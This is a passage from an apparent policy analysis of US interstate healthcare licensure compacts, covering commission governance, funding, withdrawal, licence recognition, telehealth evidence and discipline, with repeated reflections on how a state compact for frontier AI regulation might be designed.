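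California and New York might still join an AI compact, even though they have stayed out of licensure compacts. CSG reports that every state has enacted at least 20 compacts, and California belonged to the Multistate Tax Compact for decades. Nurses' unions would have less reason to fight a compact on frontier models than one that affects their members' jobs. But the complaint about lower standards could easily apply to an AI compact too. Legislators in a state with strict AI rules might refuse to accept filings or audits from a state they considered lax.

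### What sped adoption

States passed compact legislation fastest during and just after the pandemic. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* counts 46 enactments or amendments in 2021, 50 in 2022 and 44 in 2023, the three busiest years between 2015 and April 2024. The pandemic increased demand for telehealth and out-of-state staff, and many of the emergency waivers that let clinicians work across state lines were temporary. Adoption of the psychology compact, which centres on telehealth, started slowly but rose sharply in this period. The study could not establish that the pandemic caused the increase, and several new compacts became available in the same years.

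Federal money also helped. The Health Resources and Services Administration gave grants for the medical and psychology compacts. In 2021 the Defense Department began a larger programme with CSG to pay for new compacts. The department's main concern was military spouses, who may need a new licence each time the armed forces move the family to another state. CCHP's *New & Emerging Interstate Licensure Compacts* credits this programme with significantly speeding up the development of compacts across professions.

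The federal government has since begun to reward states for joining. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gave extra weight to compact members when it distributed a $50 billion rural health fund, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The $50B rural health fund's practice modernization push*. The North Dakota Legislature's *Rural Health Transformation* puts licensure compacts at only 1.75% of the scoring. Alaska, which had joined only two compacts by August 2025, still committed to pursuing five, according to CMS's *Rural Health Transformation 50 State Spotlights*. The legislature still has to vote on enacting them.

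Drafting a compact can be slow even with federal encouragement. In 2005 Congress authorised states to develop a compact on siting electricity transmission lines, but CSG and its members did not complete the text until 2012. In one respect that compact is a closer parallel to an AI compact than the nursing compact is, because it concerns the approval of companies' projects rather than the movement of workers.

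An AI compact would probably have to do without much of this help. The Trump administration opposes state AI laws and is unlikely to pay states to coordinate them. States or a foundation could afford to fund the drafting. The groups that pressed for licensure compacts, including hospitals short of staff, telehealth companies and military families, would be harder to replace. AI developers might support a compact that reduced duplicate filings, but some would prefer federal preemption.

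### Altered texts and missing background checks

Legislators can change an ordinary bill a great deal before the final vote, but CSG's guide advises them not to amend a compact bill at all, because a state that changes the terms may not have accepted the same contract. The psychology compact's commission, PSYPACT, has a separate category for states that have enacted the compact but whose laws it has not formally adopted. Those laws are "under further review".

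Legislators who want local conditions may try to put them outside the compact's terms. A 2025 nursing compact bill in Illinois required employers to make sure that nurses with multistate licences completed continuing education and supplied demographic data. This may have been a way to add requirements without changing the compact's terms for nurses. Legislators working on AI would probably want similar additions, such as Illinois's independent audits. A compact that set minimum duties and expressly allowed stricter ones would leave room for them.

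Background checks caused a longer delay, and much of it was outside the states' control. Compacts in nursing, medicine and counselling require an FBI criminal records check, and the FBI can release those records to a state agency only if the state's law meets federal conditions. Certiphi's *FBI Questions Medical Licensure Compact's Background Check Requirements* describes how the FBI told Minnesota in July 2016 that the state's medical compact law did not meet them. The FBI thought that the law might send criminal records to the compact's commission, which it regarded as a private organisation but which calls itself a governmental body. Years later, five compact leaders told Inside Health Policy that the FBI was still misreading state laws and that this was delaying or preventing states' entry into the compacts.

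Pennsylvania enacted the nursing compact in 2021 but did not fully implement it until 2025, according to HealthTrust's *NLC Map* (2026). In May 2024, a state House committee was still working on a bill to let the state police send applicants' fingerprints to the FBI. News From The States' *House panel passes background check bill for Pennsylvania nurses and doctors* attributes the delay to a breakdown in communication between the state and the U.S. Department of Justice.

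Compacts have responded by writing the FBI's requirements into their own rules. The Counseling Compact's *Rule on Implementation of CBC* (2025) bars members from sharing FBI background check results and stops a state from issuing or accepting privileges until its board uses those results in its decisions. The rule protects the other members from unchecked applicants, but under it a state can join the compact and remain unable to use it for years.

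The States Handling Access to Reciprocity for Employment (SHARE) Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the FBI's authority to release records to licensing agencies when a compact requires a background check. Agencies could tell others that an applicant had passed but could not share the details. *Statement for the Record* (2026), from the telehealth lobby group Alliance for Connected Care, includes a letter of support signed by four compact commissions and the national associations of medical and nursing boards. A House committee approved the bill 33 to 0 in June 2026, according to the committee's Democrats. The Federation of State Medical Boards called the bill a "technical correction" and urged both chambers to pass it (FSMB, 2026).

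An AI compact would have little use for criminal records but might depend on other federal information, such as the results of a federal agency's tests of a new model. Before any legislature voted on the text, the drafters would need to find out whether the agency could lawfully share those results with the states and a commission.

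## How compact commissions make rules, raise money and handle exit

Once enough states have enacted a compact, its commission takes over much of the power to run it. The compact for physician assistants (PAs) is a recent example of how drafters set up a commission and try to limit its power. The Alabama Legislature's *HB156* (2026), which passed in March 2026, contains the full text.

### Delegates and rulemaking

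Each member state of the PA compact has one delegate and one vote. The state's licensing board chooses the delegate, who must be either a board administrator or a PA, doctor or public member serving on a board or PA committee. The medical compact gives each state two votes, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact* (2025), an analysis written for Michigan legislators. If an AI compact also gave states equal votes, California would have no more say over its rules than Wyoming, although many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. That could give California another reason to stay out.

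The PA commission must meet at least once a year. Between meetings, a nine-member executive committee acts for it. The delegates elect seven members from among themselves, and a national PA association and a national certification organisation each choose one non-voting member. The committee prepares the budget and monitors whether states comply, but it cannot propose or adopt rules.

To make a rule, the commission must publish the text and its reasons at least 30 days before the vote, take written comments and offer a public hearing. A majority of all delegates must approve the rule. The commission then has to explain any substantive changes it made and any recommended by commenters that it rejected. In an emergency it can adopt a rule on 24 hours' notice, but it must go through the usual steps within 90 days of the rule taking effect.

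An adopted rule has the force of law in every member state, including those whose delegates voted against it. The states' own rulemaking procedures do not apply, and a state that joins later accepts all existing rules. The main exception is for state laws that define which medical services physician assistants may provide. If a court finds that a rule conflicts with such a law, the rule has no effect in that state to the extent of the conflict.

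Outsiders seldom seem to comment on proposed rules, probably because most licensing rules are uncontroversial. The PT Compact Commission's *Annual Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the physical therapy commission adopted rule changes without a formal hearing because nobody had commented or asked for one. The Counseling Compact Commission holds a hearing only at the request of 25 people, a government body or an association with at least 25 members. An AI commission could expect far more comments, mainly from developers and advocacy groups, and would need staff to answer them.

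### What the text fixes and what the rules decide

Every member legislature has to re-enact a compact to amend it, so any one of them can block a change by voting it down or never voting. Commissions can adopt a rule with only a majority of delegates, which gives them a strong incentive to make changes by rule wherever the compact allows it.

In 2024 the nursing commission adopted a rule that gives nurses who move between member states 60 days to apply for a licence in their new home state, as ICNLCA reports. Under the medical compact, a doctor can base an application on a licence from a state where at least 25% of the doctor's practice takes place. The compact's text did not specify how to measure the 25%, and the commission added a definition by rule in May 2025, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *FY2025 Annual Report*.

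An AI commission could use the same power to raise a computing threshold as models grow. But deciding which developers a law covers is a larger policy choice than defining what counts as a quarter of a doctor's practice. Drafters could set a range in the compact's text and let the commission adjust the threshold only within that range.

### Checks on a commission

If a majority of the member legislatures reject a PA compact rule within four years of its adoption, the rule loses its force in every member state. Each legislature has to pass a statute or resolution in the same way that it adopted the compact. The compact had 19 members in August 2025, so ten delegates could have adopted a rule in a single video meeting, and ten legislatures would have had to act to undo it. The veto might stop a rule that most states strongly opposed, but it is little help to one or two states that object.

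Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the compact's purposes or the commission's powers. The medical compact lets a person petition for review within 30 days after a rule is promulgated. The PA compact has no matching clause, and only a member state can enforce the compact against the commission. Drafters of an AI compact should probably follow the medical compact, because otherwise a company facing an unlawful rule would depend on a state to take up its case.

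Lawyers may read a commission's powers narrowly. Maryland's medical board asked whether the medical commission could administer other licensing compacts. In an opinion, the Maryland Attorney General (2024) concluded that it could not, because its only purpose was to run its own compact. Under that reading, a new AI compact could not simply hand its administration to a commission with similar terms.

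In the opinion, the attorney general also had to decide which state's law governs the medical compact. Congress has not consented to the compact, so it is state law, but its text does not specify which state's. Because the compact has more than 40 members, the attorney general gave up on consulting each state's law and applied the principles that most of them seemed to share. A court elsewhere could choose differently. An AI compact could avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the law that governs it.

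The PA commission must also meet in public and post notice on its website, usually 30 days ahead. It can close a meeting to discuss matters such as legal advice, trade secrets or a member's failure to comply. The minutes of a closed session stay sealed unless a majority of the commission or a court releases them. Much of the information about frontier models is commercially confidential, so an AI commission with the same exceptions could do a large part of its work in private.

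### Who the commissions answer to

The main objection to these commissions is that they are remote from voters and close to the professions they regulate. Voters do not elect the delegates, and no single legislature can overturn a rule. Physician assistants (PAs) can serve as delegates, and their national association has a seat on the executive committee. PAs who want to use the compact must hold a certificate from one named organisation, the NCCPA, so a certifying body with a seat on the committee could have a financial interest in the commission's decisions.

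Professional bodies also provide money. The Counseling Compact Commission's *Annual Report FY 2025* (2026) credits that year's funding to the American Counseling Association and the National Board for Certified Counselors. The commission expects fees from counsellors to help support it once the compact is fully working.

Some of the criticism has come from inside a commission. Maryland's medical board complained to the attorney general that the medical commission's executive committee was making policy without the full commission. The board's examples were giving officers a place on every committee and giving the executive committee full power over procurement. The board said the committee had also claimed that the full commission could not restrict it between meetings. The attorney general disagreed with that claim, reasoning that a committee that acts "on behalf of" a commission must accept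 the commission's limits.

Defenders can reply that every member legislature chose to join and can leave, and that states can remove their delegates. The professional bodies on the PA executive committee have no vote. Members of a profession also commonly sit on the state boards that license it, so their influence did not begin with compacts. These points answer the complaint about professional influence better than the one about remoteness, because a legislature can normally overturn its own board's rule, but to escape a commission's rule it has to persuade many other legislatures or leave the compact.

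An AI compact could make its commission more directly accountable to voters by appointing state attorneys general as the delegates. Most are elected, and they already enforce most of the main AI laws. The compact could also bar the commission from accepting donations from AI companies, which would be harder to defend than donations from a professional association.

### Where the money comes from

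The PA commission can charge its member states an annual assessment, charge PAs for using the compact, and accept donations and grants. It cannot take on obligations before it has secured the money to meet them.

Doctors' fees support the medical commission, which has never charged its member states. It processed 29,711 applications in the year to June 2025. Its reserves cover at least 36 months of operating costs, and its revenue was about 21% over budget by the end of March 2025, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *Executive Committee Minutes* (2025). The commission paid more than $30 million to member boards in 2024.

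The nursing commission's accounts are much smaller. It began its 2025 financial year with about $1.35 million in cash, collected $207,000, earned about $60,000 in interest and ended with about $1.58 million. Its only listed expense was a reimbursement of about $33,000. Running the compact probably costs more than that, because NCSBN, the association of nursing boards, supplies the staff and services.

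The Occupational Therapy (OT) Compact Commission, a small commission, reported revenue of $561,798 in its *FY25 Annual Report* (2025). It spent $153,125 on its secretariat and $104,455 on its data system, which together made up about 85% of its spending.

Other commissions rely more on the states. The Military Interstate Children's Compact Commission, whose compact helps military children change schools, took in $594,586 in state dues in the year to June 2025, about 9% less than it had budgeted, according to its *Balance Sheet* (2025). The Cosmetology Licensure Compact Commission's *Rule on Commission Fees* (2026) combines one-time state assessments with licence fees. Texas BHEC's *Notice of Proposed PSYPACT Rules* describes the psychology commission's proposal to cap each state's annual assessment at $6,000.

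An AI commission could not fund itself with small fees from thousands of applicants, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If it only kept a common form and a shared database for incident reports, state dues would probably be enough. A budget equal to the occupational therapy commission's revenue would cost each of 20 members about $28,000 a year. A commission that tested models would need expensive technical staff. It could charge developers, as New York and Illinois do, but it would then depend on a few of the companies it oversaw for its income.

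### When a member fails its duties

If the PA commission finds that a state has defaulted on its obligations, it must notify all the members, propose a remedy and offer the state training and technical help. A majority of delegates can expel a state that still does not comply, but only after the commission has tried every other means. PAs who were using the compact in that state keep their privileges for 180 days. The commission can also vote to sue the state in federal court for damages or an order to comply, and the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

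In 2024 the medical commission came close to finding Maryland in default over data entry. Maryland's board was issuing licences but had stopped recording them in the commission's computer system. Instead, it emailed the details as PDF files and asked the commission's staff to enter them. The executive director argued that only a member board could make the entries, and that the missing entries kept doctors from renewing their licences. Maryland replied that no statute or rule required it to do data entry for the commission.

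At a special meeting on 27 August, the executive committee proposed declaring Maryland in default and giving it ten days to clear the backlog. One concern raised was that the commission should have tried other steps first. The members voted 35 to 11 to postpone the matter until November and told the commission's IT manager to meet with Maryland's IT manager, according to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). In November the commission dropped the matter as resolved, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025).

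Michigan's compact law expired on 28 March 2025. That day, after 47 minutes in closed session, the executive committee of the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission voted unanimously that Michigan appeared to be in default. It authorised its lawyer to negotiate a solution or take legal action (*Special Meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2025). The minutes do not identify the default. Michigan was still a member a year later.

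Expulsion is an awkward remedy because it hurts practitioners who have done nothing wrong. It would work even less well in an AI compact for sharing incident reports, because expelling a state that stopped sending reports would only make the loss of information permanent.

Sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state from suits it has not agreed to, may also limit a commission's right to sue its members. The PA compact allows such suits, but another clause preserves the states' immunity. The US Supreme Court's *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) describes a suit that failed because of this defence. In 2018 New Jersey passed a law to leave the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, a joint agency that policed the port. The commission sued the next day and won at first, but a federal appeals court ruled that New Jersey was immune. Drafters who want an AI commission to be able to sue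 its members should therefore include an express waiver of immunity.

### Leaving a compact

A state leaves the PA compact by repealing the statute that enacted it, and the departure takes effect 180 days later. The medical compact requires a one-year wait. The delay gives practitioners time to obtain ordinary licences and the legislature time to reconsider.

Michigan needed nearly all of that year, although few of its legislators wanted to leave. The state's 2018 compact law had an expiry date, which the legislature extended once, to 28 March 2025. Late in 2024 the state House voted almost unanimously to stay in, but the Senate did not reach the bill before the term ended. Each chamber then passed its own bills in 2025 and 2026 without taking up the other's. About 3,600 doctors had used the compact to practise in Michigan.

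The chambers made a deal in March 2026, days before the deadline. Michigan Public's *Michigan has a deal to avert doctors losing licenses* (2026) reports that the Senate agreed to pass the House's compact bill. In return, the House passed a senator's bill to let an island of about 1,000 people set up a development authority. By then, the commission had stopped new applications that involved Michigan. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the compact bill on 26 March, according to the state's notice, *Michigan Expedited Medical Compact Licensees* (2026). An AI compact would run the same risk if one member's law had an expiry date, and a long notice period would reduce the damage.

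The Waterfront Commission's compact had no exit terms. New York and New Jersey created the commission in 1953, with Congress's approval, to fight corruption at the port. About 70% of the waterfront's workers were then on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80% of the work hours were on its side, and it wanted its state police to take over. After the appeals court ruled against the commission, New York itself sued New Jersey in the Supreme Court.

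The Court decided unanimously for New Jersey in April 2023. Because the compact had no rule on withdrawal, Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion applied ordinary contract law, under which either party can normally end a contract that calls for continuing performance with no end date. The Court added that states do not easily give up their sovereignty, and that neither state had meant the commission to last forever. Kavanaugh reasoned that it would make little sense to infer that each state had given the other a permanent veto over leaving.

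New York argued that older compacts without exit terms bound their members permanently. The Court answered that many of those compacts set boundaries or divided water, and its ruling does not cover those or other compacts that transfer property interests. New York also warned of sweeping consequences for other compacts, but the Court pointed out that states can write any exit terms they like. The Delaware River Basin Compact, for example, lets a state end it unilaterally only after 100 years.

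An AI compact, like the port compact, would almost certainly call for continuing regulation, so a member could probably leave at will if the text did not address withdrawal. A one-year notice period would at least give the other members time to replace shared staff and databases. The compact should also require a departing state to keep confidential any reports it had received, since developers might hesitate to send sensitive information to a commission if its members could leave and then disclose it.

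## Recognition of licences across states, telehealth and measured effects

When a state belongs to a licensure compact, its board must accept some decisions made by other states' boards. How much it accepts depends on the profession. Nurses can use one licence throughout their compact, while doctors still need a licence from each state where they practise. The arrangement for physical therapists falls between these two. If states wanted to recognise one another's filings or audits through an AI compact, they would also have to decide how much to accept.

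### Three ways to recognise a licence

In all three compacts, a practitioner has a home state, and the other member states rely on its licence. Any other member state where the practitioner practises is called a remote state.

A nurse applies to the home state's board, which checks the application against its own rules and against requirements that apply in every member state. The Nurse Licensure Compact's *Uniform Licensure Requirements for a Multistate License* (2023) lists these shared requirements, which include graduating from an approved programme, passing the national licensing examination and, for some nurses trained abroad, passing an English test. Nurses must also pass the criminal background check that the first compact lacked. The board then issues a single multistate licence, and the nurse does not have to file anything with the other member states or pay them.

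The home state must be where the nurse legally lives. *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (DePasquale and Stange, 2016) explains that a nurse who works in a member state but lives outside the compact cannot get a multistate licence. Nurses can change their home state by accident. The Nurse Licensure Compact warns about a nurse on a temporary assignment who became a Colorado resident by obtaining a Colorado driver's licence.

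A physical therapist with a home-state licence can buy a compact privilege, which is permission to practise in one remote state. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *Physical therapy licensure compact*, the therapist must have no restriction on any state licence and no disciplinary action in the past two years, notify the compact's commission, pay the fees, and meet any requirement to show knowledge of the remote state's law. The Physical Therapy Compact Commission's *Process & Requirements* also requires a driver's licence as proof of residence. The remote state's board does not reassess the therapist's training.

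Physical therapists legally allowed to practise in a state under a compact privilege have not always been able to bill health insurers there. Some insurers refused because they could not find the therapists on the state's licence-checking website. About 98% of member states now list these therapists or link to the Physical Therapy Compact Commission's register, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An AI compact would also need a public register, since a hospital buying an AI tool might otherwise ask for proof of compliance in its own state.

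Doctors have more choice of home state. It can be the state where the doctor lives, does at least 25% of their practice, has an employer, or files federal taxes as a resident (Deyo, Ghosh and Plemmons, 2023, *Access to Care and Physician-Practice Growth after the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*). The doctor must hold a medical degree and a valid licence from that state. The home board decides whether the doctor is eligible for the compact. The other states then issue their licences once the doctor pays, without checking the doctor's qualifications again, according to *Telemedicine in the United States*.

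Each licence issued through the compact is a "full and unrestricted medical license", according to the compact text reproduced in PocketLaw's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact created*. The commission estimates that 80% of US doctors meet the compact's criteria, so these are stricter than the criteria for an ordinary licence. The rest have to apply to each state in the usual way.

An AI compact that relied on a home state would need a rule for assigning each company to a state. Residence works for nurses because few people would move to find a lenient board. A developer could easily incorporate in a lenient state, so the location of its headquarters or most of its staff would be a safer test than its state of incorporation.

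### The cost of practising in five more states

Suppose a practitioner who lives and works in Ohio wants to treat patients in Indiana, Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and West Virginia, and that all six states fully participate in the relevant compact.

A physical therapist would need five privileges. The Physical Therapy Compact Commission's undated *Fee and Jurisprudence Table* lists fees of $149 for Indiana, $148 for Kentucky, $45 for Pennsylvania, $70 for Tennessee and $95 for West Virginia. The total is $507, of which $225 goes to the commission and the rest to the states. Kentucky requires an examination on its law before the first purchase and before each renewal. Tennessee requires a course within 30 days of issuing the privilege. Indiana, Pennsylvania and West Virginia require neither.

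| Practitioner | Steps with a compact | Cost with a compact | Steps and cost without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | One application to Ohio | Ohio's own licence fee | Five applications, very roughly $250 to $1,250 |
| Physical therapist | Five privileges, one examination and one course | $507, plus any examination or course charges | Five licence applications and five state fees |
| Doctor | One eligibility check in Ohio, then five licences | $700, plus five state fees | Five full applications and five state fees |

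The nursing estimate uses older fees. A nurse who already has a licence normally applies to another state for "licensure by endorsement". DePasquale and Stange put the application fee at under $50 in Colorado and at most about $250 elsewhere. A nurse could get a temporary licence in 10 days in Texas but might wait up to six weeks in California.

A doctor pays more through the medical compact than without it, because the compact's initial charge, $700 as of 2023, is added to the states' licence fees. If each of the five states charged $400, for example, the doctor would pay $2,700 through the compact and $2,000 without it. The extra $700 pays for faster licensing. An executive at a Houston cancer centre told Freer (2022), in *Accelerating Access*, that the ordinary process could take up to 10 months.

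Speed also attracts physical therapists. When the commission began surveying buyers in November 2025, an overwhelming majority said the main appeal of a privilege over a licence was quick permission to practise. Few buyers resemble the practitioner in this example, though. At the end of 2025, 9,458 people held 18,020 active privileges, an average of fewer than two each.

Delay could matter more to a frontier developer than filing fees, because New York and Illinois require a current disclosure statement before deployment. A compact could address this by making one filing take effect in every member state on the same day.

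### Telehealth and the patient's location

For licensing purposes, care normally takes place where the patient is. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* gives the example of a New Jersey patient who has to travel into New York for a video appointment because the clinician is licensed only there, even though both could make the call from home. Some patients drive to the nearest point in the clinician's state, park, and take the call in the car.

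The three compacts remove this problem in different ways. A doctor with a full licence from the patient's state can treat the patient remotely on the same terms as a local doctor. A multistate nursing licence also covers remote care. Deyo and colleagues write that the nursing compact does not support telehealth, but this appears to be a mistake, since DePasquale and Stange state that nurses can use it to practise "physically or electronically". A physical therapy privilege permits practice in the remote state, so it should cover video sessions as far as that state's rules allow.

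The psychology compact has separate rules for remote and in-person care. According to the American Telemedicine Association's *Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact* (2021), a psychologist who wants to work remotely first obtains an E.Passport certificate from the Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards, then applies to the compact's commission for authority to practise telepsychology. That authority covers patients in the other member states. The compact text in a bill before the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) limits in-person practice to 30 days in a calendar year. A psychologist who wanted to open a permanent office in another state would therefore need a licence there.

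States' practice rules still differ under all of these compacts, which is why the physical therapy examinations exist. A nurse in Ohio who advises a patient in Kentucky by video has to follow Kentucky's rules on what nurses may do, which Kentucky can enforce. Some states have required clinicians to have an existing relationship with a patient before treating that patient remotely. A doctor who quickly obtains a licence from the patient's state must still meet any such requirement.

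Licensure compacts save practitioners from seeking the same approval repeatedly, but state AI laws require few approvals and impose many continuing duties. An AI compact modelled on licensure compacts would therefore have a limited effect. If Illinois accepted a New York disclosure statement, the developer would still need an annual audit in Illinois and have to meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. To remove most of the extra work, a compact would have to make the states' duties more alike or let compliance with one state's duties count in another.

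### Pandemic waivers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, almost every state temporarily let out-of-state clinicians treat its residents without a local licence. These waivers were broader than a compact because a state could accept licences from all other states, whether or not those states accepted its own. They were also less secure, because each state could end its waiver without consulting anyone, and most expired during the pandemic.

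Even with most licensing barriers gone, relatively few patients used telehealth to see a clinician in another state. *Receipt of Out-of-State Telemedicine Visits* (Mehrotra, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) examined claims from traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About 8.4 million patients had a telehealth visit in the first half of 2021, and 5.0% of them had at least one with an out-of-state clinician.

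Patients who lived within 15 miles of another state made up a third of telehealth patients but 57% of out-of-state telehealth visits. Out-of-state visits made up 38.5% of telehealth visits by patients in the District of Columbia, compared with 1.0% in California. Nearly all of the District patients' out-of-state visits were with clinicians in Maryland or Virginia. In nearly 63% of all out-of-state visits, the patient had already seen the same clinician in person. The waivers seem to have helped people keep a clinician they already had more than find a new one.

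A compact between a few neighbouring states could therefore give telehealth patients much of the benefit. Whether states are neighbours matters less to AI companies, because they can offer the same chatbot in every state. They would gain more from a compact that included California and New York than from one among several smaller neighbouring states.

In *Expiration of State Licensure Waivers and Out-of-State Telemedicine Relationships*, Bressman, Werner and colleagues (2023) used insurance claims to identify 55,845 pairs of patients and out-of-state clinicians who had met at least twice, including once by telehealth. Licensure waivers expired in mid-2021 in three of the patients' home states and continued in five others. Over the following year, the odds that a patient saw the same clinician again were 24% lower where the waiver had expired, and 35% lower among pairs more than 200 miles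 apart. Patients did not generally switch to in-person visits with the same clinician.

The results also suggest that a local licence protects these relationships. The researchers found no drop in visits where the clinician was known to hold a licence in the patient's state. This is the closest the study comes to testing a compact, but the evidence is limited because only 262 of these patient-clinician pairs were in states whose waivers had expired. Some out-of-state care continued after it became unlawful for many clinicians. The researchers suggest that many clinicians did not know the rules had changed.

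Koumpias, Fleming and Lin (2024), in *Association of licensure and relationship requirement waivers*, studied about two million commercially insured patients around Chicago, Davenport and St. Louis, three metropolitan areas that cross state borders. All had used mental health care in 2019 and had a COVID-19 diagnosis at some point in the study. After states waived their licensing rules, out-of-state telehealth's share of all mental health visits rose by 0.84 percentage points from about 0.05%, a 1,680% increase from a very small base.

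The waivers may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers compared periods before and after April 2020, when all telehealth was growing rapidly, and had no comparison group of states that kept their licensing rules. They had a better comparison for a second policy, because Illinois kept its requirement that patient and clinician have an existing relationship while the four neighbouring states in the study waived theirs. Waiving this requirement moved more out-of-state visits online among established patients but had no significant effect on visits by new patients, the group it was meant to help.

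### Effects on where nurses and doctors work

The pandemic studies measured the effects of temporarily lifting licensing rules. Research on the compacts themselves is more relevant to whether a state should join one, and the results of the first large study were discouraging.

DePasquale and Stange examined the original nursing compact using census surveys of more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers between 1990 and 2012. They first compared changes among nurses in states that joined with those in states that did not. But a state might join because its demand for health care is growing, which would affect nurses anyway. To allow for this, they subtracted the corresponding change among doctors, medical assistants and other health workers whom the compact did not cover.

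They found no measurable increase in the number of nurses working. The estimated effect on the share of nurses in the labour force was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. For weekly hours, the interval ran from a fall of about 13 minutes to a rise of about an hour. Hospital data also showed no significant change in the number of nurses hospitals employed.

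The compact should have mattered most to nurses who lived near another member state, so the two economists repeated the analysis in 189 border counties. They again found no increase in the share of nurses who worked in a different compact state, and the confidence interval ruled out a rise of more than about 0.2 percentage points. In some alternative comparisons, however, nurses in affected counties worked 0.9 to 1.7 more hours a week. The border sample leaves out many small and rural counties because the survey data identify only larger ones.

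One explanation is that the compact removed only a small obstacle. A fee of up to $250 and a wait of a few weeks will rarely decide whether someone takes a job in another state, especially if the move also involves selling a house or finding work for a spouse. Duplicate AI filings may also be a small obstacle for large developers. If so, a compact that removed them would have little effect on where those developers offered their models.

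The study could not detect some of the work that the compact was meant to make easier. Census surveys do not record whether a nurse answers calls from patients in three states or takes short assignments in several, and the study's data end before the second compact began. Deyo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shakya, Ghosh and Norris that did find greater mobility among nurses, using data from 2016 to 2021, which include the second compact's first years.

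Marquiss (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Occupational Licensing Reforms in the Healthcare Sector*, also found that the nursing compact made it easier for nurses to move between member states but reduced their employment and wages. A larger pool of nurses for employers to choose from could explain the lower wages. The fall in employment is harder to explain that way, although Marquiss found that the compact led more people to enter higher education.

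Doctors responded more clearly. Deyo and colleagues used Medicare data to follow 145,012 doctors from 2014 to 2020, who each had one practice location at the start. They compared doctors whose states joined the medical compact at different times with doctors whose states had not joined. The compact was associated with about three to five additional out-of-state practice locations for every 100 doctors. The abstract gives a 3% increase in out-of-state practices, while the results section gives a 3.15% increase in all practices.

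The researchers advise readers to trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because their sample excludes many doctors, including any who did not appear in the data every year. They had expected the largest effect near state borders but found it among doctors in the interior. They suggest this is because many doctors near a border already had a second licence.

Doctors from member states also opened more practices in states outside the compact, a result that is harder to attribute to the compact because they still had to apply for a licence there in the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that a doctor who has set up billing and staffing for one additional state can add others more cheaply. Hospital systems may instead have been expanding across the country and taking doctors with them, in which case the compact explains less of the increase.

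The nursing and medical results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different outcomes. A nurse usually has one employer, so DePasquale and Stange looked for changes in jobs and commuting. A doctor can keep an existing practice and add a second one elsewhere, and Deyo and colleagues counted these additions. The compact also removes a larger obstacle for doctors than for nurses, if ordinary licensing for doctors can take up to 10 months.

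### Effects on patients

Allowing more practitioners to work in a state does not necessarily increase care for its residents. Goetz studied the psychology compact using listings on a large website where psychologists choose the postcodes where they appear in search results. Joining the compact increased a state's listings by 7.7% within a year. All of the increase came from psychologists already in the state who were listing themselves for the first time.

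Goetz infers that local psychologists advertised because they expected competition from outside. The effect was largest in states where a licence had been expensive to obtain, which fits that explanation. Patients may still have benefited from seeing more psychologists listed, but the underserved areas that local psychologists chose had high incomes. A listing also does not show whether a psychologist accepted any new patients.

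Some states have gone further than the compacts by accepting licences from every other state. A state can adopt this policy, called universal licence recognition, without a contract with other states. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access*, estimated what the policy added to the medical compact by studying states that had already joined the compact.

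The NBER research summary *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* (2025) reports that the share of people with a personal doctor rose after states adopted universal licence recognition. Its chart shows a rise of about six percentage points, which later settles at three or four. The researchers also report that fewer people went without a doctor because of cost, though the summary describes the chart for that measure as showing no clear trend.

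The increase in access came from doctors who stayed where they lived and practised across state lines, either by travelling or by telehealth. Doctors did not move in greater numbers, and states that recognised outside licences only for people who became residents had no significant improvement in access. The nursing compact has the opposite limit, since a nurse who moves permanently still has to apply for a licence in the new home state. This may partly explain why DePasquale and Stange found no clear effect on moves between states, though their estimates were imprecise.

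Telehealth has done less for rural patients than its supporters hoped. In the Medicare data, patients with out-of-state visits were more likely to live in rural areas than other telehealth patients (34% compared with 21%). But *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access* (Brown University, 2026) reports that the growth of telehealth did not help mental health specialists reach significantly more people in areas that had long lacked care. Both findings can be true if rural patients who already had a distant specialist moved their appointments online, while those without a specialist still could not find one. Licence recognition lets psychologists accept patients in other states, but it does not increase the hours they have for appointments.

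There is much less evidence on whether compacts affect the quality of care. The main studies of nurses and doctors measured jobs, hours and practice locations, which don't show whether patients recovered faster or suffered more mistakes. *Interstate Occupational Licensure Arrangements to Expand Access to Behavioral Health Services* concluded in November 2024 that the effects of mental health compacts on cost, access and quality still needed research. States considering an AI compact could make the compact easier to evaluate by recording beforehand how many hours companies spend on duplicate filings and how quickly each agency learns of a serious incident.

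## Discipline and enforcement across state lines

A state that accepts another state's licence needs a way to deal with a practitioner who turns out to be dangerous. Suppose a nurse who lives in Ohio takes a temporary job at a Kentucky hospital and gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient survives and complains to Kentucky's nursing board.

### One complaint in two states

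Kentucky's board handles the complaint because the patient was in Kentucky. The second nursing compact, *Nurse Licensure Compact* (2015), requires nurses to follow the law of the state where the patient is and makes them subject to that state's board and courts. If the board needs records or testimony from Ohio, it can issue a subpoena, which an Ohio court will enforce under its own procedures. Kentucky pays the witnesses' fees and travel costs.

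If a preliminary inquiry gives the board reason to believe that the complaint is not groundless and that the error, if proved, was more than a minor infraction, the board must alert the other members' boards through a shared database, even though it has not yet decided the case.

If Kentucky's board finds the nurse at fault, it can suspend or end the nurse's right to practise there, but only Ohio can act against the licence itself. The database's administrator passes Kentucky's decision to Ohio's board, which must treat the error as seriously as if it had happened in Ohio. Ohio's board can rely on Kentucky's factual findings, but it applies Ohio law and its own procedures, and it may conclude that no penalty is justified.

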